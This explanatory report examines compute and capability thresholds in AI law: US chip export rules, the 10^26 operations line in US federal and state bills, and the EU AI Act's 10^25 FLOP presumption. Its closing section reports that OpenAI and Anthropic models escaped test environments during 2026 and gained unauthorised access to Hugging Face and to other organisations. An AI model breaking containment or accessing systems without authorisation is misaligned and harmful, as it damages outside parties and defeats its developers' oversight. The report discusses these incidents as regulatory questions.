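Nvidia then did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800. The H100's processing performance is about 15,800, so getting below the limit of 4,800 would have meant giving up about 70 percent of its speed. Nvidia instead cut the interconnect from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, which let it keep the chip's full speed at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used in AI.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could exempt a chip by reducing the feature its customers would miss least, interconnect speed. Engineers could partly make up for a slower interconnect by arranging the training so that chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The rule set no limit on processing speed for chips with an interconnect below 600 gigabytes per second, so a chip ten times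 as fast as the H800 would have been exempt too.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS removed the interconnect condition in October 2023. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule uses total processing performance, which is again speed multiplied by bit length, and performance density, which is that figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) A data-centre chip is in the most restricted tier if it meets either of these tests:

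- total processing performance of at least 4,800
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92.

The A800 meets the first test with a score of 4,992. It also meets the second, because its area is 826 square millimetres and 4,992 divided by 826 is about 6.04.

According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, the density test is meant to stop buyers from purchasing more, smaller chips instead, much as they had once clustered small computers. If a manufacturer divided the A800 into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,664 and the same density as before, so each would still need a licence. If it divided the A800 into four, each would have a performance of 1,248 and fall below the minimum of 1,600, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and extra connections between them.

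The second test still has two conditions, and a chip escapes it by failing either one, but this is harder to exploit than it was under the 2022 rule. To reduce a chip's density without slowing it down, a manufacturer has to spread the same performance over a larger area, which makes the chip cost more. Dropping below 1,600 means giving up most of the performance the government is worried about.

A lower tier covers chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections. Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, also fell just outside this tier. Its 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second give it a performance of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9.

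Nvidia still designed the H20 to the limit, but the chip had about 85 percent less processing speed than the H100. It kept fast memory, which is not part of either measure and is valuable for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed.

The 2023 rule also exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", but only if their total processing performance is below 4,800. The exemption makes a numerical definition depend partly on the maker's intent, and the cap prevents Nvidia from exempting its fastest chips by selling them for games. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded the cap, so the company made a slower version for China, the 4090D, with a performance of about 4,700.

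### How quickly the limits could change

BIS revised the chip limits quickly because it could put a rule into effect before considering comments. The 2022 limits took effect two weeks after BIS announced them. The agency later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. In 2023, it replaced the metrics as well as the thresholds. It restricted the H20 without amending the definition, because it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company.

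Nvidia had the A800 on offer within about a month, while BIS took a year to publish new limits that covered it. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally buy A800s and H800s, and BIS could not recall those chips. BIS also has to publish its limits so that exporters can follow them, which means chip designers know exactly what to stay under.

Congress slowed changes to US export controls on supercomputers. The 1997 statute required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and the President had to give Congress six months' notice before raising that level. In July 1999 President Clinton could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until February 2000. Companies had expected to be selling single chips above that level by then. In October 2000 Congress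 shortened the notice period to 60 days.

The notice period did force the President to justify each increase, and Congress had reason to want that. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report supporting the new measure also failed to address all the statutory requirements. Writing the measure into law is harder to defend, because the government was still using MTOPS five years after the White House had declared it inadequate.

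If the government is slow to raise an outdated limit, exporters lose sales and officials spend time on harmless machines. Delay in tightening a limit lets the hardware the government wanted to restrict leave the country.

### The chip rules in late 2026

A chip's classification does not determine whether BIS will allow its sale. In January 2026 the agency began to review licence applications case by case for sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The H200 is still far above the limit of 4,800, because it has about the same processing performance as the H100.

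Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The 2023 rule required a licence to send such chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. It did not stop such companies from renting the chips from other owners, though BIS asked for comments on whether to regulate cloud providers.

BIS addressed renting three years later, in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions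 through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. If a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that the government has not approved, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the most restricted tier, and the rule gives the factory fewer ways than before to rebut that presumption.

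An exporter can work out a chip's performance and density from its specifications. To comply with the remote-access rule, it must also find out who will rent the chips and how much computing power they will use, and the data-centre operator holds most of that information.

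## The 10^26 line in US federal and state rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for AI developers at 10^26 operations of training compute. A vetoed California bill, three state laws and two congressional proposals have since used the same number. These measures differ mainly in what they add to it, such as a performance test, a minimum training cost, or the revenue or spending of the company. The threshold has not changed, whereas the US government raised its limit on supercomputer exports almost a thousandfold in ten years.

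Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that no research had identified 10^26 as the point at which models become dangerous. Supporters of the number mostly treated it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4 and its rivals.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" twice. The first definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full, depended mostly on capability. It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear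 weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

This definition included models that someone could easily modify to perform at that level. Developers also could not avoid it by adding safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse, to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. But a model had to meet every requirement, so one with five billion parameters was outside the definition however dangerous it was.

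A developer could not easily tell whether its model's performance was "high" enough to count. The Commerce Department was supposed to write technical conditions for the order's reporting duties and update them regularly. Until it did, a placeholder applied to any model, regardless of capability, trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences.

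The biological line was an attempt to match the threshold to a particular risk. It was a thousand times lower because models that specialise in DNA or proteins need far less compute than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. But the placeholder didn't specify what percentage of the training data had to be biological to count as "primarily". A developer could have argued that mixing in enough ordinary text raised a model's threshold from 10^23 to 10^26, even if the model learned just as much biology.

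The duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so the government could ask for information before training began. This intent is easier to prove than Tesla's intent to build a driverless car, because a company must arrange a budget, chips and data centre space before a training run of that size. Reserving 20,000 fast chips for two months leaves plenty of evidence, although the company could still say that it meant to train several smaller models.

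President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the placeholder. California legislators had already copied the 10^26 figure by then.

### The two versions of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

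The second test was meant to cover efficient future models, but it fixed the performance standard at its 2024 level. Each year more models would have met that standard, including cheap ones that people no longer considered advanced, and the definition had no way to exclude them.

The comparison would also have been difficult in 2024, because a developer would have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody had released. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model on the market to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

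After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly removed the performance test and added a minimum training cost. The final text covered a model only if training it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This excluded businesses that made small adaptations to someone else's model.

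At 2024 prices, a training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so the cost floor would have exempted nothing at first. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then fell by 90%, the same run would cost $10 million, and a developer would have to exceed 10^27 operations to be covered. The floor was in effect a compute threshold that rose as prices fell. It would have kept the law from covering increasingly ordinary models, but it would also have exempted dangerous models that were cheap to train.

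The drafters made the cost fairly hard to manipulate. Developers had to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own data centres could not rely on a low internal price. However, developers did the calculation themselves, and it only had to be reasonable.

Sources disagree about whether anyone could have updated the final version. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote that updating was "notably absent" from that version, apart from an adjustment for inflation. But the text quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027. They are right about the $100 million floor, which only the Legislature could have changed.

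Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. The performance test in the bill's May version might have covered it.

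### California, New York and Illinois

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which is now law. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition has no performance test or cost floor, but a developer's duties depend on its size. Any company that trains a frontier model has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases one and telling the state about serious safety incidents. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

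A company below SB 1047's cost threshold would have had no duties under the bill, while one below SB 53's revenue threshold still has the lighter duties. Developers therefore gain less by staying below the threshold under SB 53, and less harm results if the Legislature has set it in the wrong place.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The original version used a similar compute threshold, a $100 million cost floor and a clause covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced these criteria with California's wording, Maldonado reports. Without the cost floor, the law will continue to cover models above 10^26 operations even as they become cheap to train. It no longer covers a small model just because it was distilled from a large one.

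A developer can now train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell a smaller one distilled from it. It remains a frontier developer because it trained the large model, but the smaller model its customers use may not be a frontier model. The law does not apply to a rival that distils the same large model through its public service if the rival never trains anything above the line.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It uses California's definition but is the first state AI law to require independent compliance audits, according to Wilson Sonsini. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start later. An audit costs more than a report, so a developer close to a threshold has more to gain from staying under it in Illinois than in California.

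California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a developer needs to count a model's training operations only once. But each legislature has to amend its own law. If California's Legislature adopts one of the changes that the state's Department of Technology recommends each year, its definition will differ from the other two until New York and Illinois act too. Third Way adds that California and New York have no express power like the EU's to designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do. If a model trained with 9×10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the states would have to amend their laws to cover it as a frontier model.

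The more predictable problem is that the laws will cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, whereas the drafters had a handful in mind.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the broader draft. Both keep the 10^26 threshold and count later fine-tuning towards it, but they classify companies differently.

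| Text | Which developers of models above 10^26 are covered | Which have heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (as amended), Illinois SB 315 | All | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Discussion draft |
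| FRONTIER Act | All | "Large": revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. "Very large": revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

The June draft was the only one of these texts to exempt small companies completely, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. It would also have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A company with $30 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations has duties in California today. Under the draft, it would have had no federal duties as a frontier developer, and California might have been unable to enforce at least some of the state duties. Laws on the use and deployment of AI would have survived, according to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep.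 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The size of the gap in regulation would therefore have depended on how courts separated development from deployment.

The FRONTIER Act removes the $50 million exemption. Every frontier model developer would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor that reports at least every six months.

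The two texts also differ on who can change the definition. Under the June draft, the head of a federal AI centre would only have recommended changes each year, starting by 2028. The FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with a review at least every two years.

The bill requires the official to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But the official could only raise thresholds, so if one came to cover too little, Congress would have to lower it. This limit reassures companies that an agency will not extend the law to them, which is one of the common worries about updating that Arnold and Bernardo list. They suggest a purpose clause that limits what updates may do,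 which would address that worry without ruling out a lower threshold.

The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

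### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on spending instead of on individual models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. This is still an input threshold, measured in dollars instead of operations. It also depends partly on intent, since research counts only if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

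Part of their argument is that frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do, and that legislators can follow them without understanding training methods. US law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly, while it approves drugs one at a time because each takes years to develop. They argue that AI development is much more like finance.

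They also argue that rules about individual models would miss some risks that come from a company's conduct. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it.

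A company test also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and extend their models, and a law that requires a report for each new one gives them a reason to call a big change a small update. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Commerce Department to decide which changes are "substantial". Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, however it labelled its models.

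Arnold and Bernardo had taken the opposite view three months earlier, in their comments on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones "at present", as long as other measures accompanied them. They wanted a threshold to be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with risk, and thought compute met those criteria best. They argued that advanced models need special treatment because of the models' own characteristics, and that the companies making them "vary considerably". They also thought compute thresholds would be hard to circumvent, although they conceded that distilled models were a serious obstacle. Because compute use differs so widely between models, they expected most developers to know whether they were in scope.

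Whether compute or spending is the better test depends on the duty attached to it. Compute is the better guide to what a particular model can do, because a company can spend $1 billion on salaries and failed experiments without producing anything dangerous, and a more efficient rival can build a stronger model for less. But compute is a poor basis for a duty to vet staff or protect trade secrets, because those duties do not depend on the size of any one training run.

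Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a compromise in which a single model above 10^26 operations brings a company under the law, and the duties then apply to its conduct as a whole. They also mention requiring both a model above that line and a minimum level of spending. The FRONTIER Act does this for its upper tiers, with a minimum of $1 billion over 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in their sample statute. A company that spent $10 billion on many smaller models and ran them together would not be covered, because the bill requires a model above 10^26 operations.

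### Affiliates, partners and labs with little revenue

A company with a research budget of $3 billion could divide it among four subsidiaries that each spend $750 million, so none would reach a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with such schemes. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, and banking regulators can treat businesses under common control as one. Only five to ten US firms are at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation at one of them would be obvious.

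SB 53 and both federal texts address the problem by including affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also includes their spending. But both federal texts define an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates, but adding the words "directly or" would remove the doubt.

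Partnerships are harder to handle because affiliate status depends on control. A cloud company might hold a minority stake in an AI lab and give it free computing. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", and the lab has arguably paid nothing. The cloud company's costs don't count either, because it does not control the lab. A lab could also let an independent partner sell its model and collect only a small licence fee, which would keep most of the revenue off the lab's books.

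The FRONTIER Act counts a cost in full when a company pays or incurs it, however the company treats it in its accounts. A company that buys $3 billion of chips therefore cannot reduce its counted spending to $500 million a year by spreading the cost over six years. If it also uses the chips to serve customers, it still has to decide how much of the cost is "attributable" to developing AI, and it has a reason to keep that share low.

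A revenue test can also miss a dangerous developer that is not trying to avoid it. A new lab may operate on investors' money for years before it sells anything. SB 53 would apply only its lighter duties to such a lab, and the June federal draft would not have covered it as a frontier developer. Both use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab whose revenue jumped from $20 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act shortens this delay by recalculating every month.

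The FRONTIER Act joins its spending and revenue tests with "and", so high spending does not make up for low revenue. A lab that spent $12 billion on AI over three years and earned $40 million would be neither a large developer nor a very large one. It would have to publish reports, disclose incidents and obey any emergency order to suspend a model, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it on spending alone.

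Tests based on company size do not cover a small lab that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate the serious risks from such models.

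## The EU's 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem of dangerous models that take little compute to train. Its legal test is capability, and the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model even if it falls below the Act's compute threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the one in the American laws. It creates only a rebuttable presumption, so a model above it counts as a systemic-risk model unless its provider shows that it should not.

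### High-impact capabilities

Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model. Article 3(63) of the Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks but sets no compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evidence of what the model can do overrides this criterion. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion, but the guidelines exclude it if it does nothing else well.

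Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it meets either of two conditions:

- It has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to rise as AI improves. The definition therefore avoids the flaw in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which would have kept comparing new models with those of 2024. But a model that matches today's best will fall behind the frontier in a year or two, and could then be outside the definition even though it would help an attacker as much as before.

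The second paragraph of Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 figure has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, legislators considered compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force, and called the figure an "initial threshold" that would need to be adjusted and supplemented with benchmarks.

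Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open-source developers, who publish their models under a free licence, also lose their exemption from much of the Act's documentation duty if a model is classed as systemic-risk.

### Who has to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. The guidelines expect providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. In the notification, the provider gives that estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

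A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting compute after the main training run, because the guidelines treat everything the provider later does to the model, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company released a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and later spent another 2×10^24 improving it, the total would reach 1.1×10^25 and cross the threshold, even if the company called the update a new model.

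Article 52 ties notification to high-impact capabilities rather than to compute. Read literally, the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a provider to notify the Commission of a frontier-level model even if it was trained with only 8×10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are narrower. Until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators, they recognise only two triggers: reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. In practice, compute therefore determines which providers have to notify, although whether a model stays in the category depends on its capabilities.

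The second trigger concerns companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, or more than 2×10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 6×10^25. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. A company could train an open model to be much better at hacking with far less compute. But exceeding the threshold is only an indication that the model's abilities or risks have changed significantly, so the Commission could still argue that a dangerous modification below the threshold makes the company a provider.

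### A model above the line

Suppose a company plans to train a chatbot model with 2×10^25 FLOP and expects it to be much less capable than the best models. The company must notify the Commission and may include arguments against classification. It has no test results because the model does not exist yet. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts forecasts instead, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is likely to use.

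The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The company has a reasonable case here, because its model would be at only twice the threshold and Grok 3 used more than five times as much compute. But the company must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a close case should go against the company.

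The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission plans to reject them, it sends the company a draft decision and hears its reply before deciding. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, as they would if the finished model scored far above the forecast. This makes a deliberately low forecast less useful, although the company runs most of the tests that would expose it.

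A provider whose model does match the best models can instead argue that its "specific characteristics" mean it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines rule out the most obvious form of this argument, which relies on safeguards the provider has added or plans to add, because in the Commission's view the risks remain and someone has to keep managing them. Biden's executive order took the same approach to chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests. It is hard to think of a general-purpose model that would equal the best in the world and pose no systemic risk even without safeguards, so most rebuttals will probably be about capability.

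Article 52 is less helpful to a provider whose model has aged. Providers can present their arguments "with" the notification, but they can request a later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. A company that notified the Commission of a leading model in 2025 has no express way to argue in 2027 that rivals have overtaken the model, though the Commission could still agree to reassess it.

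### A model below the line

Suppose a second company trains a small model with 6×10^24 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a rival's much larger model, and the result matches the leading models at finding software vulnerabilities. Under the Commission's counting rules, some of the compute used to generate those outputs might count towards the total, but assume the total stays below 10^25. The guidelines do not require the company to notify anyone, so someone else would have to notice the model.

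The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The recital also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. For this model, the training inputs would count against designation, while its autonomy and popularity might count in favour. The Act does not weight the criteria, so the company could not predict the result from its own records.

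The company's duties as a systemic-risk provider would begin only when the Commission informed it of the designation, and it could have been selling the model for months by then. A company that crosses 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission is in a worse position. The Commission can still designate its model, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the company can be fined for failing to notify. A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

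The result might differ if the large model's owner had also made the small one. Because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, the guidelines interpret "model" broadly. The Commission could argue that the small model is part of the large model's lifecycle and is covered along with it. New York could not make a comparable argument under its amended law.

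The public cannot yet see how the Commission handles such cases. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a list, or any decision accepting a rebuttal or designating a model.

### Attempts to update the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt under the Act without the EU passing a new law.

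Pressure to use this power began before the Commission could enforce the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the scientific panel, also supported a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had one, so they were presumably asking for something more detailed.

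In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on how to classify models, which MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists. Three of them bear directly on Article 51:

- Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, examined compute as a stand-in for capability. They proposed adjusting the threshold at regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing it in between.
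- Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposed a way to apply the legal test directly. It takes models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks and uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few, to produce a general measure of capability. Regulators could then see which models are level with the leaders.
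- A third study proposed counting how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would help with models that have an equivalent "impact" without being the most capable.

The studies do not bind the Commission. The capability measure most closely matches the Act's wording, but it requires a finished model or at least a good forecast of its capabilities. Developers could also train their models to do well on whichever benchmarks the Commission chose. The measure would work better for deciding rebuttals than for determining which developers must notify the Commission before training.

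CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objected that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral approach of the rest of the Act. A defender could reply that the threshold only creates a presumption and that the test itself is neutral. That reply would be stronger if the Commission had adopted benchmarks, because without them providers have no official measure of their models' capability.

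An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the note "de-prioritized" work on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still designate models under the existing Annex XIII, but without that work, providers will know less about how it weighs the criteria.

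Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold and that tens of models were expected to pass the existing one within months. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the official text consolidated on July 27, 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then.

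The 10^25 FLOP threshold is now far below the compute used to train frontier models. If that compute has kept doubling every six months, it has grown 64-fold in the three years since late 2023, when negotiators settled on the figure. A threshold that had kept pace would be about 6.4×10^26 FLOP. The legal standard for systemic risk has risen as the best models have improved, so a growing share of the models above 10^25 should be able to rebut the presumption.

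A low presumption keeps the Commission better informed, but each unnecessary notification takes the provider time and money, and creates work for the Commission if the provider contests it. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26, providers would no longer have to notify it automatically about models between the two figures, and it would have to find and designate the dangerous ones itself. That would be risky while work on the designation criteria is shelved. Handling rebuttals quickly and predictably would relieve smaller European firms with less risk to safety, but the Commission would need enough staff to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

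### Research models and models for internal use

A model with high-impact capabilities can still fall outside the Act because of how its developer is using it. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that Article 2(8) excludes them from the Act's scope.

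A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Offering it through a website, an app or a download counts. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It could be responsible for the systemic risks of a model it did not train, much as an employer can become the provider of a chatbot it uses for hiring.

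The rules are less clear for a model that a company uses only internally. Under the guidelines, such a model counts as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 exempts other internal uses, but this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

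If an AI company keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it to write code and run experiments, the Commission could argue from the recital that a systemic-risk model gets no exception for internal use. But a recital can only help a court interpret the articles and cannot add duties to them, and the company has two good replies. First, the passage covers models that a provider has built into a system on the market or in service, and the company may have no such system in the EU. Second, if the model is still in research, it is not a "general-purpose AI model" under Article 3(63), so it cannot be one with systemic risk.

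This exclusion depends on purpose, and it raises the same difficulty as Tesla's beta software. The developer decides when research ends, so it could keep calling a model a prototype while using it for a large part of the company's work.

### The agents that left their test environments

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, which weakens the case for the exemption. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

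The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first used its powers that month, when it demanded information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

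In October, the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests about the two incidents. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

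Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers disagree, arguing that both incidents happened during testing, which the Act's research exemption covers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans made the opposing argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

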